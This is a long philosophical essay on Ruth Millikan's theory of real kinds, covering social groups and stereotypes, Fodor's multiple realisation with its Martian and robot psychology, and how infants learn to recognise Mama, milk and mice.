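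Unlike Elder, Amie Thomasson holds that makers' intentions help to determine what artefact kinds there are, and that this doesn't make the kinds any less real. On her view, a maker must have a concept of the thing that largely matches the concept earlier makers had. This can help a learner as much as Elder's copying does, because makers pass on a design when they pass on a concept. Her account also includes customs about how to treat an artefact. For example, people wash and reuse sponges but throw paper towels away. Someone who watches one person do this can predict what the next will do, because people copy customs too.

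### Being classed together

American doctors share attitudes to acupuncture, and in *Thoughts of Real Kinds* Millikan lists causes that could explain this. Older doctors train younger ones and serve as their models. Doctors also follow the customs of the profession, feel pressure to conform, and work under laws from the same source. As a result, attitudes spread among them, and an investigator who asks a few doctors learns something about the rest. Such inferences are only probable, since some doctors will disagree with their colleagues. They are also safer within one country, because doctors in very different cultures may have little in common beyond human psychology.

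Members of some social groups are partly alike because others class them together. A person legally becomes a doctor by being recognised as one, not by resembling other doctors closely enough, and the legal duties that follow make doctors more alike. Millikan accepts that the pressure of being considered a member can help make a social group a real kind.

Such pressure can even turn an arbitrary class into a real kind. In England, a child born on 31 August normally starts school a year before a child born the next day. Apart from the school system, nothing about their birthdays would make the two children differ. But at the age of ten, the older child is learning long division in the final year of primary school, and the younger one probably isn't. Because schools group children by date of birth and teach each group the same things, someone who finds out that one child in that year is learning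 long division can predict that the others are too.

Hacking thought that the effects of classifying people were a reason not to treat social groups as natural kinds. When we classify people, they may change how they see themselves and how they behave, which may lead us to classify them differently. The boundaries we find then depend on how we classify. Boyd replied that classifying people changes them only through ordinary causes, such as laws and expectations, which we can study like any others. A historian who invents a new category today cannot change anyone who died in 1850. Boyd admitted that the effects on living people can be large, but doubted that they are too obscure for anyone to generalise about, say, how unemployment affects wages.

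His reply is convincing, but someone who generalises about a social group should still ask how long the cause of its members' similarities will last. If England moved the date that divides the school years, later children with the same birthdays as these two would learn long division together.

### Stereotypes

Matthen says that racists mistake certain human groups for natural kinds. He takes an example from Mill, who says that Christians and Muslims differ only in what follows from their having different religions. Matthen concludes that nobody is entitled to assume that Muslims share further, unknown characteristics.

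This conclusion needs some qualification if Millikan is right about Californians. The members of one congregation learn from the same teachers and copy one another's customs, so an observer could discover that they share traits that no definition of their religion mentions, such as a favourite dish at festivals. But this does not support inferring from one member's dishonesty that the rest are dishonest. Millikan holds that each real kind supports generalisations only over its own range of properties, so a congregation can be a real kind with respect to its festivals but not with respect to honesty.

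To tell a grounded generalisation from a stereotype, we have to ask what could have made the members alike in that respect. There is a plausible answer for the doctors' attitudes to acupuncture. Boyd mentions "Jewish physics" as a label that critics of ideology would regard as purely nominal. In the 1930s the German physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark used it to attack relativity and much of quantum theory, and Stark extended the attack to Werner Heisenberg, who was not Jewish. A theorist's descent was no reason to expect theories to share a fault, so a physicist who found an error in one could not have inferred anything about another.

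People generalise about groups too readily, and a stereotype can help to produce the similarity it describes. If employers refuse to hire members of a group because they believe them to be unreliable, many members will be poor. The generalisation that they are poor then has a ground, which is the employers' behaviour. Someone who instead attributes the poverty to the members' nature has explained a true generalisation incorrectly, and will wrongly expect the poverty to continue if employers change their practice.

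### A school for the rich

Matthen adapts an example from Sober to ask which causes of likeness should count. Snooty Hall is an imaginary school that admits only children whose parents' income is at least a million dollars a year. Its pupils are alike in their clothes, health, means of travel and many other ways, some of which nobody has noticed. Matthen asks whether the pupils are a natural kind and, if not, whether the only reason is that an admissions policy is not part of nature. He directs the question at Boyd's theory, but it applies equally to Millikan's.

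Millikan cannot dismiss the case by pointing out that the policy makes nobody rich. In her *Reply to Boyd*, the principle behind a kind has only to explain why its members are alike, and the policy does explain why any two pupils both have rich parents. The pupils are also alike in many other respects, because a great deal follows from having rich parents. A museum that admitted only red triangular objects would have the same sort of policy, but little else follows from being red and triangular.

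A better reply is that the inductions extend beyond the school. On the first day of term, anything we learn about one new pupil that is due to their parents' wealth applies equally to rich children at other schools in the same society. The new pupils have no further reason to be alike, so they are not yet a kind of their own. They belong to a larger group, the children of very rich families in that society, who are alike partly because their parents use the same shops and doctors and imitate one another. A place at Snooty Hall reliably indicates that a child belongs to this group, much as a red triangle can reliably indicate a road sign.

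After a few years the pupils have more in common, because they have had the same teachers, obeyed the same rules and picked up one another's slang. Copying and a shared environment are the causes Millikan describes, and they do make the pupils a small real kind. The admissions policy is not needed for this, since a boarding school that chose its pupils by lottery would produce the same sort of likeness. A school that taught only the rich, separately and by post, would produce much less. We could learn the words of the school song from one former pupil of Snooty Hall, but we could not infer the height of the next pupil we met.

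Millikan's account therefore counts the school as a real kind, whether or not its admissions policy is natural. Matthen raises the same question about animals and people that choose mates like themselves, but a learner needs to know only whether the cause makes the members alike. The drawback is that there are a vast number of real kinds, including most schools, offices and football clubs. Anyone who wants to keep the term "natural kind" for groups that matter to science can use Millikan's narrower class of "proper historical kinds", which probably doesn't include Snooty Hall.

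## Human, Martian and robot psychology

Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens in front and a retina behind. Their last common ancestor had at most a few light-sensitive cells, so neither sort of eye derives from the other in the way a new screwdriver derives from an old one. The two sorts of eye do the same job, but Millikan argues in her 1999 paper that doing the same job is not enough to make things alike in other ways. If it were, we could learn about octopus eyes from human ones, and perhaps about the minds of unrelated creatures from our own. She is arguing against Fodor's account of psychology, and her examples include Martians and intelligent robots.

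### Fodor's special sciences

A state is multiply realised if things with different physical make-ups can be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in mammals, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. The idea fits well with functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. On a crude version, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to distress and attempts to escape.

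Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used multiple realisation to argue that sciences such as psychology and economics will probably never reduce to physics. He took reduction to require matching each kind in those sciences with a single physical kind. His main example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. People can pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unlike things. If the list happened to match a kind in physics, Fodor wrote, it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He thought psychology was probably in the same position, since different nervous systems may do the same thing by different means, and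 automata could do it without neurons.

Fodor also used this physical variety to explain why the laws of special sciences have exceptions. Suppose pain usually causes fear. Most of the physical states that realise pain then cause, by physical law, states that realise fear, but a few do not. The psychological law fails in those few cases, although no physical law does. Millikan asks why, if some of these states do not lead to fear, it is more than an accident that any of them do. She also denies that exceptions are a sign of multiple realisation. Generalisations about cats have exceptions too, because cats are a historical kind, and generalisations about people would still have them even if everyone's brain worked the same way.

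### Laws that hold by definition

Millikan grants for the sake of argument that psychological words name functional states, and that these states can be multiply realised. It is a further claim that a single science deals with these states wherever they occur, and she thinks nobody has shown it to be true.

Millikan's argument begins with the strictest sort of functional definition, which defines all mental states together. In a tiny psychological theory of this sort, injury causes pain, pain causes fear, and fear causes flight. On this definition, a Martian is capable of pain only if injury puts it into a state that causes a second state, which causes flight. We have to establish all of this before we can say that Martians feel pain. It is then true that pain causes fear in Martians, but we have not discovered a law, because we would not have called the two states pain and fear if the first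 did not cause the second. A discipline that worked out what follows from such definitions would be a priori, like mathematics, not an empirical science.

If injury puts a Martian into some inner state, that state meets half of the definition. Predicting from the human case that it will also lead to flight is an ordinary induction from people to Martians, so there has to be a reason for people and Martians to be alike. Millikan argues that fitting the same definition does not supply that reason. She compares the case to mathematical models of economic bargaining, which biologists also use to study the evolution of animal behaviour. The same equations may fit a wage negotiation and a contest between two birds, but we cannot find out anything else about the birds by studying the negotiation.

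The empirical part of psychology concerns properties that are not in the definition. For example, people tend to remember a painful episode by its worst moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. Our tiny theory implies nothing about memory, so a Martian could satisfy it and still remember pain differently. Millikan concludes that human, Martian and robot psychology would have to be separate sciences, except for robots whose designers copied the principles from humans or Martians. Copying is the kind of causal link that lets us learn about one car from another, and how much we could learn about such a robot from people would depend on how much the designers had copied.

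Boyd objected that psychological properties do not have a priori definitions. In her *Reply to Boyd*, Millikan agrees and says she was only working out what would follow if they did. A functionalist can therefore avoid the first part of her argument by using research to determine pain's causal role. The second part still applies, because two unrelated creatures could turn out to have states with that role and share nothing else.

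Millikan's argument separates human psychology from Martian psychology, but the abstract of her paper goes further and lists ape psychology as another science necessarily different from human psychology. Her argument doesn't support this, because people and apes have common ancestors, which is the sort of reason for likeness that she requires. Rats and people both learn to fear a sound that regularly precedes a shock, and in both the learning depends on the amygdala, a part of the brain inherited from early vertebrates. A psychologist who generalises from rats to people about this learning is relying on a historical kind that includes both.

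### Kim on pain and projectibility

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing pain with jade, which is two different minerals, so tests on one are no evidence about the other. More generally, joining two things with "or" does not turn evidence about one into evidence about the other. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates this with 50,000 arthritis patients whom ibuprofen has helped. Each has arthritis, and therefore has "arthritis or lupus". If these cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, even though the records include no information about lupus.

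Suppose pain is one neural state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Then, Kim argues, being in pain is equivalent to being in one or other of these states, and if the list is too mixed to be projectible, pain isn't projectible either. His example is the generalisation that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If this is true of humans, it is because of how human brains are wired. Martians have different wiring, so we should not expect it to be true of them just because it is true of us. Psychology would then divide into a separate theory for each type of physical structure.

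Kim and Millikan disagree about what makes human psychology possible. Kim thinks it depends on the "fortunate fact" that humans are physically much alike in the relevant ways. Millikan attributes this likeness to their common history. If a Martian had a brain wired exactly like ours, Kim would put it in the same psychological kind as us. Millikan would presumably exclude it, like the tiger that lightning assembled by chance, because it doesn't share our history.

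According to Block, Fodor (1997) answered Kim in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years* by arguing that jade is a closed list, because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade. The list of things that could realise pain is open, since silicon pains are possible even if there are none. Block replies that this seems to help Kim, since an open list is even less likely to be projectible than a closed one.

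Fodor's better argument was that special sciences exist and succeed. Mountains consist of all sorts of rock, but geologists still make good generalisations about mountains. He thought nearly everything we know suggests that very complicated events among tiny particles somehow settle into stable large-scale patterns. He admitted that he did not know why they do or, as he put it, why there is anything except physics. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, finds the metaphysical picture behind this "immensely implausible".

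Millikan can accommodate Fodor's examples more easily than Kim can. She distinguishes mechanisms that work on different principles from mechanisms that only embody the same principle in different ways. In the second case, looking more closely tells us what a thing consists of but not how it works. Mountains seem to be like this. High ranges generally have deep roots because the earth's crust floats on denser rock, and this explanation is the same for granite and limestone. Gresham's law also has a single explanation, since people who pay in silver and people who pay in shells all prefer to keep what is worth more. But this is a human preference, and we could not assume that Martian traders shared it. To refute Millikan, Fodor would need things that work on different principles, have no common history, and still resemble one another in many ways that nobody has checked.

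### What selection explains about shared functions

David Papineau and Graham Macdonald, in separate essays of 1992, thought that natural selection might supply such cases. If injury leads to avoidance by one mechanism in one animal and by a quite different mechanism in another, the shared result looks like a strange coincidence. They answered that each mechanism exists because it produces that result. Selection, or learning by trial and error, favoured whatever would get the animal from injury to avoidance, and the materials available were different in each case.

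Millikan accepts this as an explanation of why different mechanisms serve the same function. Some animals see with a lens and others with the many facets of a compound eye, because both arrangements helped their ancestors to see. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters all swim well with different bones and muscles. But she denies that the explanation gives us a kind to learn about. We learn why all these animals can swim, having already grouped them as swimmers, and gain no reason to expect them to be alike in anything else.

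Millikan describes the swimming motions of animals such as alligators, otters and penguins as astonishingly similar, which overstates the similarity. An alligator sweeps its tail from side to side, an otter bends its spine up and down, and a penguin beats its wings. These differences support her conclusion. Whales look much like large fish, but their tails move up and down because they descend from land mammals whose spines bent that way when they ran. A whale's ancestry is therefore a better guide to how it swims than its way of life is.

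Papineau remarked that every hot water heater has a thermostat, though manufacturers build thermostats in many ways. If so, things that share a function would also share a further feature. Millikan replies with heaters she has used. In her childhood home, a tank over the coal furnace heated the water in winter and had no thermostat. A flat in England had a heater that came on with the kitchen tap, and at camp she used a black plastic container that stood in the sun. Anyone who says that these are not really hot water heaters has made having a thermostat part of the definition. Millikan does not discuss the possibility that heaters share thermostats for historical reasons, rather than by definition or because of function alone. A plumber who has found thermostats in a hundred modern tanks can safely expect one in the next, because manufacturers copy one another's designs and obey the same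 safety rules. The plumber is therefore learning about a historical kind.

### The case from convergent evolution

Block offers a stronger reason to expect unrelated minds to be alike. In Disney films teacups think and talk, but in the real world anything that can do so needs more structure than a teacup. He calls this the Disney Principle. The laws of nature limit the ways of doing a difficult job, and for thinking the limits may be severe. Selection alone does not determine how the job gets done. But if there are only a few ways to do it, unrelated creatures will end up with one of the same few solutions and all its side effects.

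Desert plants show how much we can learn from this sort of convergence. The cacti of the Americas and the succulent euphorbias of Africa evolved separately from leafy ancestors. Plants in both groups store water in thick green stems, many have spines, and most open their pores at night, when they lose less water. A botanist who knew only cacti could predict several things about an African euphorbia that looked like one. But the euphorbia has poisonous, milky sap, while most cacti have clear, watery sap. The botanist could have predicted the milky sap only from the plant's relatives, such as the poinsettia.

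Block makes a similar distinction within psychology. Some properties of a mental state result from selection or design within natural constraints, while others are peculiar to the machinery that realises the state. For example, during the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain in their teeth at high altitude. Air Force dentists traced it to old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Expanding air in the sinuses was somehow reviving the earlier pain. Selection is very unlikely to have favoured this effect, and Block would not expect to find it in creatures whose pain has a different physical basis, unless they and we had inherited it from a common ancestor, an exception that Millikan's account requires.

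Block takes his example of a property that does carry over from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Shepard found that when an animal has learned to respond to one stimulus, its rate of response to other stimuli falls exponentially as they differ more from the first, with difference measured in a suitable psychological space. This exponential curve fits pigeons judging colours and people judging Morse code, and Shepard showed that a good engineer would build it into any creature that had to generalise in a world like ours. Block would expect the next evolved creature, and even an all-purpose artificial one, to show the same curve. He adds that this case is not typical of experimental psychology, since someone could discover the curve largely by thinking about the problem.

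Millikan anticipates part of this case. She considers the idea that an ecological niche might force a whole set of traits on any species that occupies it, and replies that a species makes its niche as it evolves rather than filling one that already exists. Houseflies live in our houses and eat our food, but this has not made them more intelligent. She accepts that unrelated species in similar niches often resemble each other, presumably for good reason, but denies that a few illuminating comparisons amount to laws.

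This is a good reply to anyone who relies on selection alone, but it does not answer Block's point about physical limits. An eye that forms a sharp image has to control the path of light, wherever and however it evolved. If such limits made all image-forming eyes alike in many respects, the same physical reason would explain the likeness between any two of them, and they would form an eternal kind by Millikan's definition. The same could be true of minds. Millikan writes that a single science of rational beings as such is "quite out of the question", but her theory does not justify ruling it out in advance. In the *Reply to Boyd*, she makes the more modest objection that Papineau and Macdonald propose a ground with no historical dimension, while the interesting higher kinds in biology are generally historical.

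The evidence so far favours Millikan on how much unrelated creatures share. Godman (2015), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, argues that selection for a function supports at most a generalisation or two about that function, too few for a scientific kind. Godman cites Mark Couch's review of eyes that may have evolved separately, which found few generalisations true of them all. Moths and eagles both have wings, but what we learn about one moth's wings is likely to be true of other moths and false of eagles. Papineau himself acknowledged in 2010 that typical natural kinds enter into many laws, and that patterns due to selection might not.

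Minds are also harder to test than eyes. To find out whether a trait belongs to evolved creatures in general, we have to count separate origins, not individuals, because relatives may have inherited it from a common ancestor. All of humanity counts as one case, like a large handful of marbles from a single bag. Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated in 1977 that eyes had evolved at least 40 times. Suppose an observer starts out expecting some unrelated lineages to have a trait and others to lack it (*a* = 10 in the formula from the discussion of ether). If 40 separate lineages all turn out to have the trait, the observer's confidence that the next one will have it rises from 0.5 to about 0.83. Two lineages would raise it only to about 0.55, and high intelligence seems to have evolved separately only a handful of times, with octopuses as the usual example besides ourselves.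 Block's principle may well be true of minds, but we have very few cases from which to learn the limits.

### Different mechanisms within one species

Fodor also suggested that psychological states might be multiply realised among human beings. Millikan objects that he showed only that this was possible and gave no evidence that it was true. People do not digest food with different enzymes or sweat for different reasons, so she asks why their brains should vary more than the rest of their bodies. Differences of detail do not amount to multiple realisation, since people's livers vary in size but work on the same principles.

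Learning gives her one good reason to expect real variety. People discover different ways to do long multiplication in their heads, hold a pencil or get to New York. Some get what they want from others by charm and some by threats. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had other ways of recognising things that most people recognise by sight or hearing. People are also born with broadly similar needs, so they reliably find some way to get food when hungry and company when lonely. A psychologist can therefore predict what people will achieve better than how they will achieve it. The most dependable laws of psychology may be of this rough sort, and Millikan describes them as laws for humans, "not for rational beings generally".

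Godman makes a similar point about culture. Many people in north-eastern Brazil recognise a group of illnesses that they attribute to strong emotions. In one of these, *peito aberto* ("open chest"), a woman's compassion for others and her own suppressed anger push her chest open and let in harmful influences. People can pass on this knowledge through speech, gestures or writing, so its physical form varies widely. But an anthropologist who learns about the illness from one woman can still expect much the same account from that woman's neighbour, because both women learned it from the same tradition. Godman concludes that such traditions are multiply realised and also support many inductions. The example is consistent with Millikan's theory, because the inductions rest on a history of copying. But it shows that she was too quick to treat physical variety as unimportant for historical kinds,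 since teaching and imitation can preserve a likeness through many changes of material.

### Hearts, beliefs and people

In the *Reply to Boyd*, Millikan explains that she thinks proper functions, not causal roles, make mental states what they are. Her own theory of mind therefore also groups states by what they are for, and she has to say whether these groups are real kinds.

Millikan argues that in general they are not. She uses hearts as her model. A fly's heart is a tube along its back, while a human heart has four chambers, and a surgeon cannot learn to repair one by studying the other. Both are hearts because both are for pumping. Millikan calls hearts a proper-function category and says that beliefs that it is raining form another, whereas dogs and people are real kinds.

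On the strict functionalist definition, a state counts as a belief only if it interacts with other mental states in the right way, so a creature must conform to the whole theory to have any beliefs at all. For Millikan, membership in a proper-function category depends on what a thing is for, even if the thing fails to do it. She therefore does not have to treat psychological laws as definitions. But we can predict even less from the category alone, since something can be a heart without pumping.

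One object can belong to both a functional category and a real kind. My heart and yours belong to the category of hearts, and they are also parts of two members of a real kind, which is why a surgeon who has operated on one knows where to find the valves in the other. Function may even help keep the members of a real kind alike, as when people copy household screwdrivers that work. A Martian tool for turning screws might have the same function, but if it was not copied from our screwdrivers, we could not infer the shape of its handle from theirs.

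This distinction limits what we can expect a function-based theory of mind to explain. Teleosemantics may explain why a state in a Martian's head is a belief that it is raining, if the state has the right sort of history and function. But we cannot learn from it how quickly Martians forget such beliefs, what sorts of evidence mislead them, or whether they dislike getting wet. We would have to study Martians to find out, and we might learn quite quickly after the first few, because Martians would presumably be alike for reasons particular to them.

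## How an infant recognises Mama, milk and mice

Someone who has learned that Martians dislike getting wet can use this knowledge only if they can tell that another creature is a Martian. A kind's ground makes its members alike whether or not anyone notices, but a learner also has to recognise the kind when they meet it again. Millikan calls this reidentification, and in her 2000 book she describes it as the most central problem for cognition.

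We need to remember a thing's properties because most of them do not show in any one encounter. If every cat we met were eating a fish at the time, we would not need to remember that cats eat fish. The hidden properties need not be deep or theoretical. Sugar tastes sweet only in the mouth, a cat scratches only if someone disturbs it, and nobody can see the design on the front of a quilt from the back. But a thing that shows different properties on different occasions is hard to recognise as the same thing. Millikan calls this "a sort of paradox", because the same variation makes knowledge of the thing both worth storing and hard to apply.

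In her example, a hungry person knows that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the refrigerator. If their mind stores the first fact under a diamond and the second under a heart, with nothing connecting the two symbols, they will go hungry despite knowing everything they need to find a meal. Millikan admits that the symbols are a caricature, but the point applies to gathering knowledge as well as using it. Someone who doesn't realise that two encounters were with the same thing cannot combine what they learned from each.

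The solution to the paradox is to recognise a thing by whichever of its properties are perceptible at the time, and then to expect the others. A person who hears a purr behind the sofa can expect claws, because cats are a real kind.

Nobody can do this perfectly. A baby that waited until it was certain would almost never identify its mother, so Millikan thinks learners do better to be less cautious and to pick up as many fairly reliable signs as they can. Suppose, for illustration, that a baby can recognise its mother by her face, voice, smell, touch and footsteps, and that each sign is available half the time, independently of the others. The baby could recognise her on half of their encounters with one sign, and on 1 − 0.5⁵ of them, or about 97 per cent, with all five. But every sign also produces some mistakes, so one that often misleads may do more harm than good.

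### Following a thing and meeting it again

Millikan thinks that the ability to reidentify things develops in layers. The most basic layer is the ability to follow an object with the eyes, head, hands and ears. She thinks much of this ability may be inborn. A baby who watches a cat walk behind a chair and come out on the other side sees one cat throughout, without having to work this out from its markings. While following the cat, the baby can learn how it looks from behind, how it moves and what it sounds like, and can later use any of these to recognise it.

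A baby who tracks the family dog, Fido, is also tracking a dog, and some fur and bone. For Millikan, what the baby is learning about depends on where it later applies what it learned. Similarly, a student who dissects a frog called Kermit is learning about frogs if the student applies the results to other frogs. Müller and Kelter, commenting on her 1998 article, objected that nothing about Mama determines whether a baby should track Mama, mothers, women or redheads, so the choice must come from the baby. Millikan could accept this, and replied that learners always track things for some purpose.

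The next layer is perceptual constancy, which lets the baby respond to the same shape, colour or voice in the same way even when the senses receive something different each time. A round plate seen from an angle casts an oval image on the retina but still looks round. White paper looks white at noon and at dusk, and a familiar voice sounds familiar through a door.

Once the cat has left the house, the baby can no longer follow it and must recognise it when it comes back. Millikan calls this conceptual tracking, because the learner understands that it is the same cat but does not perceive this directly. She suggests that babies have some inborn help, and cites evidence about faces and smells. In a 1991 study, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that babies less than an hour old turned further to follow a moving pattern that looked like a face than one with scrambled features. In the 1970s, Aidan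 MacFarlane hung a breast pad from the baby's mother on one side of the baby's head and a pad from another woman on the other. By about six days old, babies spent more time turned towards their own mother's pad. The face study shows only that newborns are interested in faces in general, but MacFarlane's babies could tell their mother from someone else. Faces and smells are both useful signs because they stay the same when people change their clothes and posture.

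Older learners can also use tests and inference. A chemist identifies a metal by testing it, and someone who sees a green coating on a roof may conclude that it contains copper. We can also rule things out. The woman speaking French can't be Sally, because Sally doesn't know French, and the ring in the window can't be real gold, because real gold would cost more. Almost anything we know about a thing can therefore help us recognise it. Another commentator, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, pointed out that such beliefs may eventually replace the early methods altogether. Millikan agreed, saying she no longer recognised her mother by smell.

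### Recognising without describing

Millikan holds that a baby can have a thought of mice without first having thoughts of a mouse's properties or of the individual object that has them. The baby would need both if recognising a mouse meant judging that some object has the properties of a mouse, as many philosophers and psychologists have assumed.

According to *Thoughts of Real Kinds*, a baby that recognises Mama by her smell need not have any thought of the smell. The essay compares this with seeing that a red ball is the same colour indoors and outdoors. Children can do this, and their visual systems must register the scene's average brightness to do it, but nobody supposes that they have thoughts about average illumination. A thought, as Millikan uses the word, is a representation with several possible uses. If a baby's sensitivity to a smell only makes the baby recognise Mama, it is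 not yet a thought of the smell.

Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch replied in their commentary that this only hides the description inside a mechanism. In their simplest example, a dead ant gives off oleic acid, which prompts other ants to carry the body out of the nest. They will do the same to a live ant with oleic acid on it. Hauser and Fitch thought that whatever an animal's brain stores to make such recognition possible counts as a description, even if the animal cannot think about it separately.

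Millikan agreed that a nervous system must respond to properties, but denied that this amounts to having concepts of them. An animal with a concept of a smell could also think of other things as having it. She also doubted that ants have a concept of dead ants, since an ant does not learn new ways to recognise them or anything more about them. She was more willing to accept that vervet monkeys have concepts of their infants. When researchers played a young vervet's call through a loudspeaker, its mother looked towards the speaker and other females looked towards the mother. But if the infant had died a day or two before, the mother did not respond, so her reaction depended on more than the sound.

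Much of this dispute is about the word "description". If any stored sign counts as one, Millikan's babies have descriptions. Her more important claim is that the signs do not define the thing recognised. A person may recognise their mother by her face and voice, but a stranger with the same face and voice would not be their mother. Millikan says the same of kinds. Some people recognise red pines by their bark and others by their needles, but neither sign makes a tree a red pine.

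A baby also doesn't need thoughts of individual mice to have a thought of mice. Recognising mice is useful because we can apply what we learned from one mouse to another without telling them apart. Milk is a clearer case, since nobody keeps track of separate portions to learn that milk is good to drink. Likewise, we don't need to think of separate meetings with a person to learn about them. If we had to begin with the idea of a meeting with Xavier to learn that Xavier knows Greek, we would already need a concept of Xavier, and Millikan argues that this would lead to a regress.

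With Mama, milk and mice alike, a learner therefore has to recognise the thing again and know what sorts of knowledge will carry over. Millikan calls this the common structure of substance concepts. She compares her account to the first stage of David Marr's theory of vision, which covers what vision is for and leaves how the brain does it to later stages.

The order in which children learn words gives Millikan some support. Between about eighteen months and two years, children learn dozens of names for people, kinds and stuffs, while words for colours, shapes and sizes come later. This would be surprising if a child had to think of properties first. But the psychologist Katherine Nelson noted in her commentary that common nouns make up less than half of a child's first words, and that many of these name events, places or times, such as "bath", "park" and "morning". Colin Allen added that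 animals may notice what a thing is doing before noticing its kind. Chickens have a special alarm call for predators in the air, and they sometimes give it when a raccoon appears on a screen above them. The order in which children learn words is also weak evidence because a child may be able to think about colours before learning to name them.

### Helen Keller, the child and the chemist

A child recognises sugar by its taste and a chemist by laboratory tests. We could say that they have the same concept, because both can recognise sugar and learn about it, or different concepts, because they do so in different ways. Millikan traces this ambiguity to how we talk about abilities. Whether two people who tie their shoelaces by different methods have the same ability depends on whether we care about the result or the method.

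Millikan avoids ambiguity by distinguishing a concept from a conception. A child and a chemist share a concept of sugar, but each has a different conception of it. A conception consists of a person's ways of recognising a substance and their expectations about which of its properties will carry over to other encounters. The chemist's conception is more reliable and suggests more questions, but both conceptions are of the same substance.

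Millikan gives the example of Helen Keller, who learned a large English vocabulary and used it to talk about the same things as everyone else, even though she got most of her information through touch and vibration. She probably recognised dogs by smell, so her conception of dogs may have had little in common with her readers'. If a conception defined what a word was about, Keller and her readers would have been talking about different things. Millikan concludes that speakers of a language need not share any one way of recognising what a word names.

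The psychologist Frank Keil asked in his commentary why gaining a new way to recognise dogs should change a child's concept, when learning a new fact about dogs does not. Starting to recognise dogs by their fur as well as their bark seems much the same as learning that dogs have fur. Millikan answered that conceptions do change. Her own account also makes it hard to separate facts from methods of recognition, because almost any fact about dogs may help someone recognise one. But this does not undermine the distinction between conceptions and what they are about, because the bark and the fur both help the child recognise the same animals.

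### Hearing that it is raining

Millikan thinks that hearing someone talk about rain is one more way of recognising it, like feeling it wet on the skin, seeing it grey through a window, or hearing the different sounds it makes on a roof and on the ground. When rain falls on English speakers, she says, it can also sound like "Hey, guys, it's raining!" She regards speech as a medium of perception, like light, and compares a speaker to a camera or a microscope, which picks up patterns from its surroundings and passes them on in another form.

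Speech differs from sight in two obvious ways, neither of which Millikan considers fundamental. First, seeing a thing normally shows us where it is, while hearing about it often does not. But television doesn't show us where the newsreader is in relation to us either. Second, people say false things much more often than our eyes deceive us. But an oar in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Millikan also cites the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's evidence that people tend to believe what they are told unless they make an effort not to, and are more likely to believe it if they have to count backwards by threes at the same time.

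We can even have a concept of something we would not recognise by sight. Few people could pick out molybdenum in a laboratory, but anyone who knows the word can recognise when a speaker is giving them information about it. Millikan offers her readers a concept of African dormice just by mentioning them. From the name, readers know they can ask the questions they would ask about any animal, such as what it eats. This is how she explains why children learn words so quickly. She estimates that they learn five to nine a day between the ages of two and six, or about 7,000 to 13,000 in total, most of them without anyone explaining what they mean.

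The philosopher Tamar Gendler objected in her commentary that a hearer must interpret what a speaker intends. "I am dying" means one thing from a laughing eight-year-old and another from a tearful cancer patient. Millikan compared the child's remark to the oar that looks bent in water, since in both cases we don't believe the appearance. This does not fully answer Gendler, because she was asking how we know what a speaker means, and Millikan's reply is about whether we believe it. But we can learn about molybdenum from speech whether or not we call this perception. Speech also affects how much a person can learn from a few encounters of their own, because a vet who tells us one fact about cats may be passing on what people learned from thousands of cats.

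Names may also help us group things we can already see. Cangelosi and Parisi, two of Millikan's commentators, simulated a population of creatures that ate mushrooms. A small neural network controlled each creature, and those that ate more edible mushrooms and fewer poisonous ones left more offspring. In some runs, the creatures also received one signal with every edible mushroom and another with every poisonous one. The networks in these runs came to represent edible mushrooms as more like one another and less like poisonous ones, and the creatures chose their food better. The signals were always correct, whereas the people a child learns from sometimes make mistakes. Even so, the result fits Millikan's description of new words as seed crystals around which fuller concepts form.

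### The duck and the ball

Millikan's main evidence about how infants follow objects comes from an experiment in Xu and Carey's *Infants' Metaphysics* (1996). A baby sat facing a screen on a small stage. A toy duck came out from one side of the screen and went back, and then a ball did the same on the other side. The baby never saw both at once. An experimenter then removed the screen, revealing either both toys or only one. An adult would expect two. Babies tend to look longer at things they do not expect, so a baby who also expected two should have looked longer than usual at a single toy.

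Twelve-month-olds did this, but ten-month-olds did not. The younger babies did expect two toys behind the screen if they had briefly seen both together at the start, so they were not simply bad at remembering hidden objects. They could use the toys' positions to work out how many there were, but apparently not the difference between a duck and a ball.

Two further studies found the same change between ten and twelve months. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, let babies reach into a box and measured how long they kept searching after taking out one toy. Xu, Carey and Welch (1999), in *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, showed babies a toy duck standing on a toy car. When a hand lifted the duck by its head and the car came up too, twelve-month-olds looked longer than when the duck came up alone, but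 ten-month-olds did not. Xu and colleagues suggested that babies at first use only the concept of a physical object to work out where one thing ends and another begins, and that they may acquire concepts of kinds such as duck and car later in the first year.

In 1998, Millikan concluded instead that if young babies follow objects by their movement and position and ignore their properties, they can learn which properties change while they watch and which stay the same. A baby who assumed that things never change their appearance would lose track of its mother whenever she put on a hat. By following her movement instead, a baby can learn that hats are a poor sign of who someone is, and use a better sign to recognise her the next day.

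Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues (2012), in *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy*, confirm that babies usually fail the original task until near the end of their first year, but younger babies pass some other versions. Teresa Wilcox reported in 1999 that babies of four and a half months could use a difference in shape or size to tell that there were two objects. When one object went behind a screen and a different one came out, the babies looked longer if the screen was too narrow to hide both. They did not use a difference in colour until about eleven and a half months. In 2002, Luca Bonatti and colleagues found that ten-month-olds expected two objects if one looked human and the other did not. Xu found in the same year that nine-month-olds passed the task if they heard a different name for each toy, but not if they heard "a toy" for both.

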